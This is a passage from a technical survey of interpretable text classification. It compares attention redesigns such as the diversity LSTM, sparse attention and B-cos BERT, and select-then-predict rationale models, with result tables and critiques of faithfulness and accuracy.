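The evidence about architecture is the clearest. Serrano and Smith trained versions of their networks in which each vector depended on the whole text, on a few neighbouring words or on one word alone. The less context the vectors contained, the fewer words Serrano and Smith had to remove to change the label. With no context, attention ranked the words about as well as gradients did, or better. The table shows how much accuracy the networks with one attention layer over all the words lost when they had less context.

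| Dataset | Whole text (recurrent) | Neighbouring words (convolutional) | Single words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 75.5 | 73.1 | 72.3 |
| IMDb (ten ratings) | 49.1 | 48.2 | 45.4 |
| Amazon reviews | 56.6 | 54.4 | 50.2 |
| Yelp | 62.3 | 60.7 | 58.2 |

Removing all context lowers performance by 3 to 6 points. Keeping only the neighbouring words lowers it by 1 to 2 points and still gives explanations that need far fewer words than the recurrent network's.

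Without context, however, attention has little advantage over a linear classifier, because each word has a fixed attention score and a fixed value for each class, much as it has a fixed weight in FastText. On Yahoo Answers, the network without context, whose attention weights are the easiest to trust, scored 72.3%. This is the same as the published accuracy of FastText, which a person can read without attention weights. On Amazon reviews the network scored 50.2%, ten points below FastText, but this comparison is less reliable because Serrano and Smith's recurrent networks also scored well below published results there.

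## Experiments with attention redesigned to explain better

Attention weights are easiest to trust when each vector contains no context, but removing the context lowers accuracy. Researchers have therefore tried to keep the context and still get word scores that explain the prediction. Most of these attempts change the network or its training, so the explanation is built in. One is a post-hoc method that computes better scores from the attention weights of a trained BERT without changing the model.

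### Keeping the vectors distinct

In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) attributed the weakness of attention to the similarity between an LSTM's vectors, which lets very different weights give the same prediction. They measured this similarity with conicity, the average cosine between each vector in a text and the mean of all of them. Conicity equals 1 when every vector points the same way. On eight text classification datasets, it was between 0.46 and 0.77, compared with 0.02 to 0.25 for random vectors.

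They tried two remedies. The orthogonal LSTM removes from each new vector ĥₜ the part that points in the same direction as the sum s of the previous vectors:

hₜ = ĥₜ − (ĥₜ·s / s·s) s

If the previous vectors add up to (2, 0) and the new one is (3, 1), the network keeps only (0, 1). The diversity LSTM is less strict, keeping the ordinary LSTM design but adding conicity, multiplied by a constant, to the loss that training minimises.

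The table shows accuracy for the diversity LSTM, an ordinary LSTM and a network without context, all with attention. The last two columns give the share of attention on a rationale. A separate program chose each rationale, a small set of words from which the network could still predict the label.

| Dataset | Ordinary LSTM | Diversity LSTM | No context | Attention on rationale, ordinary | Attention on rationale, diversity |
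|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 81.8 | 80.0 | 80.1 | 35% | 62% |
| IMDb | 89.5 | 88.5 | 88.3 | 47% | 76% |
| Yelp | 95.6 | 95.4 | 92.9 | 44% | 57% |
| Amazon | 93.7 | 92.9 | 87.9 | 35% | 40% |
| Anaemia | 88.5 | 90.1 | 88.3 | 61% | 74% |
| Diabetes | 92.3 | 92.0 | 85.4 | 74% | 83% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 93.6 | 91.0 | 87.7 | 63% | 88% |
| Tweets on drug reactions | 87.0 | 87.0 | 80.6 | 28% | 76% |

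The diversity LSTM loses 0.6 points on average, and the orthogonal LSTM loses 1.5. On both sets of film reviews, though, the diversity LSTM is only about as accurate as the network without context, to within a fraction of a point, so the penalty may have removed most of the benefit of context there. On Yelp and Amazon, the diversity LSTM keeps most of that benefit.

Attention moved towards the rationales on every dataset. The gain on Amazon is doubtful because the rationales there also grew, from 16% to 24% of the text.

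Mohankumar and colleagues also found that shuffling the weights now changed the predictions, and that erasing vectors in order of attention changed the label sooner. The shuffling result follows almost automatically once the vectors differ, and it doesn't show that a vector describes its own word. Gradients are better evidence because they measure the effect of the words themselves. The correlation between attention and gradients rose on all eight classification datasets, from 0.55 to 0.79 on Yelp for example, but fell from 0.58 to 0.51 on the entailment dataset SNLI.

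The heat maps became more plausible too. Punctuation makes up 11% of the tokens in the Yelp reviews. It got 29% of the ordinary LSTM's attention but only 3% of the diversity LSTM's. Annotators preferred the diversity LSTM's heat map for 72% of the Yelp reviews they judged.

### Tying each vector to its word

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, worked more directly on the link between a vector and its word. Training for classification gives an LSTM no incentive to preserve information about a neutral word such as "plot", so the vector at that position can end up as a summary of the whole sentence. They compared three ways to prevent this:

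- Concatenation attaches the original word vector eₜ to the context vector hₜ.
- Tying adds a penalty to the loss, proportional to the average of ‖hₜ − eₜ‖², the squared distance between the two vectors.
- Masking hides 15% of the words during training and makes the LSTM predict them as a second task.

The table gives F1 and the number of points lost when Tutek and Šnajder shuffled the trained attention weights.

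| Dataset | F1, ordinary | F1, tying | F1, masking | Lost by shuffling, ordinary | Lost, tying | Lost, masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 | 83.5 | 82.8 | 5.0 | 18.0 | 15.6 |
| AG News | 95.9 | 95.0 | 95.2 | 3.9 | 14.6 | 6.6 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9 | 91.4 | 91.5 | 14.1 | 43.2 | 66.0 |
| IMDb | 88.3 | 87.1 | 87.5 | 13.4 | 43.3 | 26.5 |
| Anaemia | 92.4 | 91.3 | 89.7 | 22.4 | 27.6 | 37.7 |

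Tying lowered F1 by 0.7 points on average and made the predictions depend much more on the weights. Concatenation made little difference except on 20 Newsgroups, presumably because the final layer does not have to use the attached numbers.

Another measurement explains the change. Tutek and Šnajder passed the vector at each position through the final layer by itself. On AG News, the ordinary LSTM gave the predicted class an average probability of 0.89 from a single position, so almost any word could receive all the attention without changing the label. With tying, the average was 0.62.

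Sensitivity to shuffling does not guarantee faithfulness, because a network could gather all its evidence in the vector for the final full stop and put all its attention there. Tying makes this less likely, because such a vector would be far from the original vector for a full stop. Tutek and Šnajder call their method "by no means foolproof" and note that most of these datasets have no human-marked evidence to check against. In preliminary tests with three LSTM layers instead of one, the effect of tying on IMDb halved.

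Neither team closed the accuracy gap. Their LSTMs scored between 80 and 84 on SST, while BERT reached 92% in the comparison by Lai and colleagues.

### Sparse attention

Another approach makes the network attend to only a few words. Softmax gives every word a positive weight. Sparsemax instead chooses the non-negative weights that sum to 1 and are closest to the raw scores, and many of these weights are usually exactly zero. For scores of 1.0, 0.8 and −0.5, softmax gives weights of 0.49, 0.40 and 0.11, and sparsemax gives 0.6, 0.4 and 0.

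Attention weights apply to vectors that mix several words, so a short list of weights may be less interpretable than it looks. In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) tested how much this matters by comparing attention with two kinds of gradient, one measuring the importance of each vector and the other that of each word. The table gives Kendall's τ for an LSTM.

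| Dataset | Vectors, softmax | Vectors, sparsemax | Words, softmax | Words, sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| SST | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

Sparse attention ranks the vectors almost perfectly. This is nearly automatic, since a vector with zero weight adds nothing to the summary. Agreement with word importance improved only on SST, and in a small transformer it fell on all three datasets. Meister and colleagues conclude that nobody should assume sparse attention is more interpretable.

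One of their supporting results is unclear. They write that sparser attention spreads importance over more words, but they report negative correlations between this spread and a parameter they define as increasing sparsity, which would mean the opposite. They also cite a 2020 study by Treviso and Martins in which sparsity did help under a different measure. They don't report separate accuracies for their sparse networks.

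Sparsity might help more if it applied to every layer of a transformer, because each vector would then mix fewer words. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, added a switch to each attention link in a trained language model. Further training turned off as many links as possible while keeping the prediction loss near its original level. In the seven-billion-parameter model OLMo-7B, only 0.44% of the links stayed active, and the loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Explaining most of the model's behaviour on simple tasks then required up to 100 times fewer links between components.

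These models predict the next word, so the results don't show whether sparse links would reveal why a text gets its label. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists the need to fine-tune a trained model as the method's main limitation.

### Training attention on words that people marked

A more direct way to get plausible heat maps is to show the network which words people consider important. Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *HateXplain*, collected 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab for this purpose. Three people labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and annotators marked the words that justified the label in hateful and offensive posts. They marked between five and six words per post on average, out of about 23 tokens.

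Mathew and colleagues turned these marks into target attention weights. Suppose all three annotators mark the first word of a four-word post, two mark the second, and nobody marks the others. The averages are 1, 0.67, 0 and 0. Softmax turns them into weights of 0.41, 0.29, 0.15 and 0.15, which leaves 30% of the attention on unmarked words. Dividing the averages by a "temperature" of 0.2 before applying softmax gives about 0.83, 0.16, 0.01 and 0.01. For normal posts, every word has the same target weight. Training penalises the network for wrong labels and for attention that differs from the target.

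Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, trained only one of BERT's 144 sets of attention weights in this way. The set was in the eighth layer, and they used its weights from the position whose vector goes to the classifier. The table compares their method, SRA, with the original HateXplain training and with masked rationale prediction, which first teaches BERT to guess which words people marked. Plausibility is the F1 score for picking the words that people marked.

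| Network | Accuracy | Plausibility | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, ordinary attention | 62.1 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Recurrent, HateXplain training | 62.9 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| BERT, ordinary attention | 69.0 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| BERT, HateXplain training | 69.8 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| BERT, masked rationale prediction | 70.4 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
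| BERT, SRA | 69.6 | 0.65 | 0.42 | −0.01 |

SRA's attention matches the words people marked much better than ordinary BERT's does. People had marked 94% of the words it highlights. On a stricter score, which counts whole passages as matches only if they overlap by more than half, SRA scores 0.54 and ordinary BERT 0.13.

Faithfulness hardly changed. SRA's sufficiency improved, but its comprehensiveness fell slightly, meaning that removing the highlighted words affected the prediction a little less than it did for ordinary BERT. These results only partly support the abstract's claim that SRA's explanations are more faithful. With the original HateXplain training, the recurrent network's highlights became more plausible but not more faithful, and BERT's became worse on all three measures.

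This may be because SRA trains one set of attention weights to highlight the words people would mark, while BERT's 143 other sets can carry the information it needs for the label. Eilertsen and colleagues found similar results for every set they tried in layers 6 to 11. They take this as a sign of robustness, but it could also mean that the trained set has little influence on the prediction.

The changes in accuracy are too small to matter, since SRA's accuracy varied by 0.7 points between training runs. The accuracy figures also don't reflect a loss on posts that mention a targeted group, where the AUC for separating hateful or offensive posts from normal ones fell from 0.76 with ordinary BERT to 0.71 with SRA.

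Human marks are also an uncertain standard. *HateXplain* reports only moderate agreement on its annotations. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) argues that combining the marks by majority vote hides reasonable disagreement about what makes a post hateful, but *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (2026) still uses the averaged targets.

### Accuracy on familiar and new topics

If people mark the real evidence, learning from their marks should make a classifier more accurate, especially on new topics where shortcuts fail. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) tested this in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* by training four transformers of similar size on 14 tasks, with and without a penalty that pulled the last layer's attention towards the marked words. Average F1 was higher with the penalty in 27 of the 56 combinations of model and task.

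In one dataset, the task is to decide whether a sentence contains an argument about a topic such as the minimum wage. This dataset has separate tests for familiar and new topics. The table gives F1 without the penalty and the relative change with it.

| Transformer | Familiar topics, F1 | Change | New topics, F1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.81 | +1% | 0.69 | +14% |
| ModernBERT | 0.73 | +1% | 0.70 | −3% |
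| Pythia | 0.74 | −7% | 0.71 | −7% |
| GPT-Neo | 0.68 | −1% | 0.67 | −3% |

BERT's F1 on new topics rose to about 0.79, nearly as high as on familiar ones. Training on the marked words may have kept it from relying on the vocabulary of particular topics. But the other three did worse on new topics, so BERT's gain is weak evidence that the method works in general. Kamp and colleagues cite similarly mixed earlier results, including gains of 0.4% to 3% on familiar data in one study and no dependable gain on new data in another.

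Some large improvements started from poor baselines. ModernBERT's F1 on HateXplain rose by 22%, from 0.50 to about 0.61, which is still below BERT's baseline of 0.66. That gain came from marking every word that at least one annotator had chosen. Marking only the words that all annotators had chosen gave a 14% gain, so the disputed words seem to contain useful information.

Kamp and colleagues also checked whether the penalty made BERT and Pythia rely more on the marked words. If it had, predictions from those words alone should have moved closer to predictions from the full text, but they did not. A classifier can therefore gain accuracy from human marks without relying more on the marked words.

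### Learning word scores from BERT's attention

*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) leaves BERT unchanged, so accuracy stays the same. A small separate network, ExpNet, estimates whether a person would mark each word as important. For each word, ExpNet takes 24 attention weights from BERT's last layer. Each of the layer's twelve sets of weights supplies two, one from the classifier's position to the word and one from the word to the classifier's position.

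Mihaila trained ExpNet on two tasks and tested it on a third. HateXplain had human marks, but the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied the training marks for film review sentences and for CoLA, a set of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The F1 scores below measure agreement with human marks in the test sets.

| Method | Film reviews | CoLA | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
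| BERT's average attention | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Best established method | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| ExpNet | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

ExpNet did best on all three tasks, but the comparison favours it. The established methods had to highlight a fixed number of words in every text, such as 15 on CoLA, while ExpNet could vary the number. Measured by AUROC, some gradient-based methods ranked the words slightly better than ExpNet on CoLA and HateXplain. Random highlighting also beat every established method on CoLA, so ExpNet's lead over them there means little.

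The larger problem is that Mihaila measured only plausibility. He avoided deletion tests because they create unnatural text, but agreement with people cannot replace them. ExpNet doesn't use BERT's final layer or the predicted label. If the final layer were changed so that every label flipped, the attention weights would stay the same, so ExpNet would highlight the same words. It also learns only from texts that BERT classified correctly. When BERT is wrong because it relied on an irrelevant word, ExpNet may well highlight the words that should have decided the label.

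### Networks whose output is a sum of word contributions

Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *B-cos LM*, rebuilt BERT so that its score for a class is exactly a sum with one term per token:

score = Σᵢ wᵢ(x)·eᵢ

Here eᵢ is the input vector for token i, and wᵢ(x) is a set of weights that depends on the whole text x. An ordinary BERT almost has this form, but its layers also add constants that don't belong to any word. Wang and colleagues removed these constants, along with some functions in the final layers that don't fit the formula.

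They also changed how each unit responds to its input. An ordinary unit computes w·x. A B-cos unit scales w to length 1 and multiplies the dot product by |cos(x, w)|^(B−1), where B is 1.5 in the main experiments. This factor is 0.95 when x and w point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of 0.9, and 0.32 when the cosine is 0.1. Training therefore favours weights that line up closely with useful patterns, which concentrates the contributions on fewer words. The network starts from BERT's pretrained weights and learns the task and the new form together.

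Accuracy fell by about one point on AG News and two on a two-class version of HateXplain. On IMDb it fell from 94.1% to 89.9%, which is about 70% more errors. The lower figure is roughly the accuracy of Suvanto's linear n-gram classifier on the same reviews. Extra pretraining in the new form raised the B-cos network's accuracy to 91.8%.

The table gives comprehensiveness, multiplied by 100. For each network, the post-hoc column shows the best of several methods, including LIME.

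| Dataset | Ordinary BERT, attention | Ordinary BERT, best post-hoc | B-cos BERT, best post-hoc | B-cos BERT, built-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 24 | 52 | 58 | 64 |
| IMDb | 27 | 58 | 70 | 75 |
| HateXplain | 28 | 45 | 45 | 60 |

The built-in contributions score highest on every dataset. Part of their lead over ordinary BERT comes from the network itself, since LIME also scores higher on B-cos BERT for AG News and IMDb. A network that relies on fewer words will lose more confidence when those words are removed. The fairest comparison is between the last two columns, where the built-in contributions lead by 5 to 15 points.

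Wang and colleagues also joined two texts from different classes and measured how much of the positive contribution to each class came from the text of that class. The built-in B-cos explanations did better than any post-hoc method on AG News and HateXplain. On IMDb, a sampling version of Shapley values on ordinary BERT scored 71, one point more than the B-cos explanations. Five annotators rated the B-cos explanations as easier to understand and closer to their own reasoning than those from three post-hoc methods.

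The contributions add up as in a linear classifier, but a person can't look up the weights in advance, because the weights for "dull" can change when "never" comes before it.

A model that relies on fewer words can also rely more on a bad shortcut. In the HateXplain test set, 49% of the posts containing the word "black" are toxic. Ordinary BERT labelled 53% of them toxic, B-cos BERT labelled 57%, and a B-cos version with B raised to 2.5 labelled 74%. The explanations at least make such a shortcut easier to find.

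### How the designs compare

The changes below are relative to the same kind of network without the redesign. For B-cos BERT, faithfulness is compared with that of the best post-hoc method on ordinary BERT.

| Design | Type | Change in accuracy | Change in faithfulness | What remains opaque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity LSTM | Built in | −0.6 points on average | Closer agreement with gradients on all eight classification datasets | How context changes the vectors and weights |
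| LSTM with tying | Built in | −0.7 points of F1 on average | Predictions depend more on the weights, which is indirect evidence | How context changes the vectors and weights |
| LSTM with sparse attention | Built in | Not reported separately | Better match with vectors, no consistent gain for words | Which words each vector reflects |
| BERT with SRA | Built in | +0.6 points, within the variation between runs | Sufficiency better, comprehensiveness slightly worse | The other 143 sets of weights and all other layers |
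| BERT with ExpNet | Post hoc | None | Not measured | All of BERT, and ExpNet itself |
| B-cos BERT | Built in | −1 to −4 points | Comprehensiveness higher by 12 to 17 points | How the whole text sets the weights for each word |

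## Experiments with classifiers that see only selected words

The redesigned attention networks still process the whole text, so a prediction can depend on words that the explanation leaves out. In a select-then-predict model, the classifier receives only the words selected as the rationale.

### A selector, a mask and a classifier

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two networks together. They work in three steps:

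- The selector reads the whole text x and gives each word a probability of being kept.
- The program draws a mask m from these probabilities, with a 1 for every word it keeps and a 0 for every word it drops. It multiplies each word's vector by its mask value, which turns the dropped words into zeros.
- The classifier receives only the result, m⊙x, and predicts the label y.

Nobody marks rationales for the training texts. Training uses the labels alone and minimises

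cost = (prediction − y)² + λ₁ Σₜ mₜ + λ₂ Σₜ |mₜ − mₜ₋₁|

The second term adds a penalty for each word kept. The third adds a penalty for each switch between keeping and dropping words, so a phrase receives a smaller penalty than the same number of scattered words.

The table applies this to the sentence "The plot is thin, but the film is never dull". The label y = 1 means "positive", and the predictions are invented. λ₁ is 0.02 and λ₂ is 0.04.

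| Words kept | Prediction | Squared error | Length penalty | Scatter penalty | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| "film", "never", "dull" | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| "never", "dull" | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| "dull" | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.87 |
| None | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

"Never dull" has the lowest total loss only because the penalties suit this review. Without penalties, keeping all ten words would give the lowest loss. With penalties five times as large, "never dull" would have a total loss of 0.41, more than keeping nothing. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) found in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* that real selectors do tend to collapse into keeping either every word or none.

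### Why the selector is hard to train

Gradient descent adjusts each number in a network slightly, in whichever direction lowers the loss. A mask can't change slightly, because each word is either included or excluded. Averaging the loss over all possible masks, weighted by their probabilities, would give a smooth quantity to minimise. But ten words allow 1,024 masks, and a 145-word beer review, the average length in Lei and colleagues' data, allows more than 10⁴³, which is far too many to average over.

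They therefore draw a few masks at random and estimate the gradient as the average of

cost(m) × ∂ log p(m|x)/∂θ

where θ stands for the selector's parameters. Each training step moves against this gradient, which makes expensive masks less likely. If the program draws "never dull" and "dull" for the review above, it pushes down the second mask almost ten times as hard as the first. The estimate is noisy, because each mask has a single cost and nothing indicates which word was to blame.

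Training can also get stuck on the selector's first choices, which are close to random. If the classifier adapts to them too quickly, it will reward the selector for repeating them. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) lists this among six common faults of the design.

*Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (Bastings, Aziz and Titov, 2019) avoids the noisy estimate. Its method draws a number between 0 and 1 for each word, stretches the range to between −0.1 and 1.1, then sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. Many mask values are then exactly 0 or 1, while gradients can pass through the values in between. The method also lets the user set the share of text to keep, instead of searching for penalties that produce it.

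### Accuracy at different shares of the text

Lei and colleagues tested their model on beer reviews with separate star ratings for appearance, smell and other aspects. A network that read the full reviews had a mean squared error of 0.0087 on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to a typical error of 0.47 stars out of five. The select-then-predict model came close to this while keeping few of the words. However, the full-text network was only slightly more accurate than a linear SVM on words and bigrams, which had a typical error of 0.50 stars after training on all 1.58 million reviews. The SVM's typical error was 0.62 stars when it was trained on 260,000 reviews.

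The selected words were usually about the right aspect. When the model kept 14% of the text to predict the appearance rating, 96% of those words came from sentences about appearance, compared with 81% of the words with the highest attention weights and 38% of the SVM's highest-weighted words. These results depended on training with reviews whose ratings for different aspects of a beer diverged. Those ratings tend to rise and fall together, so praise for the taste also predicts the score for appearance.

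Bastings and colleagues sorted film review sentences into five classes. Their classifier reached 45.8% accuracy with about 40% of the words, compared with 47.4% for the full text. The older method of sampling masks reached 42.2% with a similar share of the words. Most of the words their selector dropped were neutral.

Jain and colleagues trained the two networks separately. Their method, FRESH, first trains BERT on the full texts and scores every word by its attention weight or gradient. It then trains a new BERT on only the highest-scoring words. The scores don't need to explain the first network faithfully, because the second one makes the predictions.

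The table gives macro-F1, multiplied by 100, when each method picks individual words and keeps the same share of the text. FRESH uses attention weights here. "Sampled masks" is the 2016 method and "clipped masks" is the 2019 method, both rebuilt with BERT.

| Dataset | Average words | Share kept | Full text | FRESH | Sampled masks | Clipped masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 17 | 20% | 90 | 81 | 74 | 59 |
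| AG News | 30 | 20% | 94 | 91 | 92 | 72 |
| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | 349 | 10% | 73 | 66 | 47 | 50 |
| Movie reviews | 728 | 30% | 95 | 94 | 87 | – |
| MultiRC (questions about a passage) | 297 | 20% | 68 | 63 | 64 | 44 |

FRESH loses five points on average. The loss is largest on SST, where keeping a fifth of a sentence leaves three or four words, and smallest on full-length film reviews, which repeat their verdict. People could tell whether a film review was favourable 84% of the time from a random passage containing 30% of it, and 92% of the time from the passage FRESH chose.

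The comparison puts the older methods at a disadvantage. Their selectors tended to keep everything or nothing, so Jain and colleagues cut the selections to a fixed length at test time, which the classifiers had not been trained for. Sampled masks also gave unstable results on SST, with scores between 47 and 84 over five training runs. The best of those runs beat FRESH, whose scores stayed between 80 and 82.

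On the two sets of short texts, FRESH's restriction of BERT to a fifth of the words removed roughly all of BERT's advantage over a linear SVM, an interpretable classifier that sums word weights. In the benchmarks described earlier, an SVM that used every word scored between 79 and 81 on SST and 92 on AG News.

### How many sentences a label needs

The ERASER benchmark covers tasks that need different amounts of evidence. DeYoung and colleagues tested sampled masks and a pipeline in which one BERT learns to find human-marked evidence and another classifies from it. *Why do you think that?* (2020) later trained a model, without human-marked evidence, to choose one sentence and predict from it alone. In the table below, FEVER is the task of deciding whether a passage supports or refutes a claim, and e-SNLI is an entailment task. All figures are macro-F1, multiplied by 100.

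| Dataset | Full text | Sampled masks, no human marks | Pipeline with human marks | One sentence, no human marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 87.0 | 71.8 | 87.7 | 90.1 |
| MultiRC | 65.5 | 64.8 | 63.3 | 65.2 |
| Movie reviews | 97.0 | 92.0 | 86.0 | 53.3 |
| e-SNLI | 96.0 | 90.3 | 73.3 | – |

On FEVER, a classifier that saw only one selected sentence lost no accuracy. On movie reviews, the single-sentence model did little better than guessing. That result exaggerates how much text is needed to classify a review, because the model's score had a standard deviation of 14 points across training runs, which suggests that training often failed. Learning to find one decisive sentence among dozens is hard with only 1,600 labelled reviews.

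The score for sampled masks on FEVER shows that accuracy figures can be misleading. The model scored 71.8 even though the selected words had no overlap with the evidence people marked. Presumably it predicted the label from the wording of the claim, which such models usually receive along with the passage.

### Two methods from 2025

Brinner and Zarrieß avoid the loss of accuracy by letting the classifier read everything. A single transformer predicts the label from the full text and also gives each word a mask value between 0 and 1 for every class. To train the masks, the program builds two altered texts:

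kept = m⊙x + (1 − m)⊙b

removed = (1 − m)⊙x + m⊙b

Here b is a sequence of empty padding tokens, so a word with a mask value of 0.3 becomes a mix of 30% the word and 70% padding. Training rewards masks for which the kept text still gives the right label and the removed text does not. All these steps are smooth, so the method needs no random sampling. The altered texts train only the masks, and the classification part learns from unaltered texts.

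The table gives F1 scores on film reviews and on INAS, a set of 954 paper abstracts labelled with hypotheses from invasion biology. The last three models predict the label from selected words only. One of them adds a second classifier that predicts the label from the discarded words, and the selector is trained to make that classifier fail. A2R adds a classifier that uses a softer selection of words.

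| Model | INAS | Movie reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 77.6 | 96.5 |
| Self-trained masks | 77.7 | 97.5 |
| Selector and classifier | 75.3 | 93.0 |
| With a rival classifier | 70.3 | 95.5 |
| A2R | 65.4 | 95.5 |

Self-training does not reduce accuracy, and its one-point gain on film reviews means that about two more reviews out of 200 are classified correctly. Predicting from selected words lowers accuracy by 2 to 12 points on INAS and by 1 to 3.5 points on the film reviews.

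However, with self-training the classifier sees every word, so there is no longer a guarantee that it relies only on the selected ones. The mask therefore has to be tested like any other explanation. The results are encouraging. On INAS, comprehensiveness was 0.70, compared with 0.59 for the best post-hoc method, although that method had better sufficiency. But training rewards almost exactly what these tests measure, so good scores are partly a result of the training objective.

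The other method keeps the original design but changes what the selector learns from. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Breaking Free from MMI* that a selector trained to help prediction soon gains little by selecting more evidence. Suppose a review says that the food is delicious and that the writer likes it very much. If each statement adds 3 to the score, the first raises the probability of "positive" from 0.50 to 0.95, but the second can raise it only to 0.998, so training only weakly rewards the selector for including it. In their tests with altered rationales, accuracy rose only slowly once more than about 60% of the words were genuine.

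Their method, N2R, instead rewards the selector when the classifier's encoder computes a vector with a large norm from the kept words. The idea is that a network responds strongly to features it has learned to use and weakly to everything else. The table compares N2R with the 2016 design when both keep about 15% of the text. "Match" is the F1 score for picking the words that people marked.

| Dataset | Accuracy, 2016 design | Accuracy, N2R | Match, 2016 design | Match, N2R |
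|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 78.2 | 82.3 | 66.5 | 72.7 |
| Beer, aroma | 81.7 | 86.9 | 65.8 | 68.7 |
| Hotel, service | 96.5 | 97.4 | 46.8 | 48.6 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 97.2 | 97.4 | 35.6 | 39.8 |

These networks are small and recurrent. With BERT and about 10% of the text, N2R reached 93.5% on appearance and 91.0% on aroma, compared with published figures of 91.5% and 84.0% for the older design. The main comparison doesn't include a full-text classifier, so it shows progress among selection methods but not how much accuracy is still lost by using only selected words.

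The hotel results also show that accuracy and rationale quality are only loosely connected. On cleanliness, N2R's classifier was right 97% of the time, although people had marked fewer than a third of the words it received.

### What the guarantee covers

If the classifier received only "never dull", it can't have used "thin", however complex it is. Attention heat maps don't provide this certainty. But it applies only to the classifier. The selector read the whole review, and "thin" may have affected which words it kept. Deleting "thin" from the review could therefore change the rationale and even the label, although the original rationale didn't include "thin".

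Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't show why it selected a particular rationale or how the classifier used it. The classifier is still BERT, and its prediction may depend on the meaning of "never dull" as praise, or only on a learned association between the word "never" and favourable reviews. A short rationale makes this easier to investigate, because a person can try every combination of its few words and see how the prediction changes.

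A more serious problem is that the selector can encode the label in its choice of words. Like most reviews, the example contains both a comma and the word "the". Suppose the selector predicts the label, then keeps only a comma if the review is favourable and only "the" if it is not. The classifier then only has to learn that a comma means "positive" and "the" means "negative". Accuracy could be as high as that of a full-text network, and the guarantee would still hold, because the classifier would use only the comma or "the".

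Such a code can arise without anyone intending it. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) shows that training the selector and classifier together can create a link between the selected words and the label even when the two are unrelated in the original data. For example, early in training, a selector might happen to keep commas slightly more often in favourable reviews. The classifier would learn to use this pattern, and further training would then push the selector to strengthen it.

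A selector can predict the label itself and then keep words that match, such as "never dull" for "positive" or "thin" for "negative". The classifier then merely confirms a prediction that the selector made for unknown reasons. Brinner and Zarrieß call this the problem of the dominant selector. A reader would notice a rationale that consists of a comma, but this problem is much harder to notice because the selected words look convincing.

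Even human rationales can reveal the label. The e-SNLI instructions required annotators to mark at least one word of the first sentence in entailment and contradiction pairs, but forbade them from marking any of its words in neutral pairs. A classifier given only the marked words can therefore recognise every neutral pair by the absence of words from the first sentence, without using the meaning of either sentence.

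FRESH removes one reason for a selector to encode the label in its choice of words, because its selector never learns from the second network's errors. The selected words can still reveal the label, since their scores come from a network that has already read the full text and predicted a label. A classifier trained on the selections can learn any pattern that connects them with that prediction. N2R's selector doesn't receive the prediction error either, so it should be less likely to develop a code that looks deliberate. Clipped masks give the selector another way to pass information to the classifier, because a kept word can carry any value between 0 and 1.

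*MIL-BERT* (2026), a select-then-predict model for long documents, derives performance guarantees for idempotent selectors, which would keep every word if run again on their own selection. Running the whole model on the selected words alone must then give the same label as running it on the full text. This handles the influence of discarded words better than the basic guarantee does, but it doesn't prevent the selection from serving as a code for the label. For example, a selector that reduces a review to a comma, and leaves a lone comma unchanged, is idempotent.

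### Rationales covering 4% of a pathology report

Hidden reasons and codes in the selection are less of a concern when specialists choose the rationales. In *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability of Clinical Text*, Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025) used 99,125 passages that specialists had highlighted in cancer pathology reports to justify the primary site of the tumour. The passages averaged about 14 words and roughly 4% of the text, in reports of almost 600 words. They trained transformers to choose among 69 sites from the highlighted passages alone, from the reports with the passages removed, or from the full reports. The table gives test results for two versions, one with an extra attention layer for phrases.

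| Training text | Accuracy, basic | Macro-F1, basic | Accuracy, phrase attention | Macro-F1, phrase attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationales only | 80.1 | 43.7 | 78.0 | 42.6 |
| Reports without rationales | 88.1 | 55.3 | 90.0 | 57.9 |
| Full reports | 88.5 | 56.7 | 90.0 | 59.7 |

The test used full reports for all the models, so the eight-point drop in accuracy doesn't show that a specialist's rationales contain too little information. A network trained on 14-word passages was given about 550 words at test time, most of them unlike anything in its training data. Its 80% accuracy despite this mismatch suggests the rationales are quite informative. A true select-then-predict model would read only rationales in both training and testing, and its accuracy could be higher or lower.

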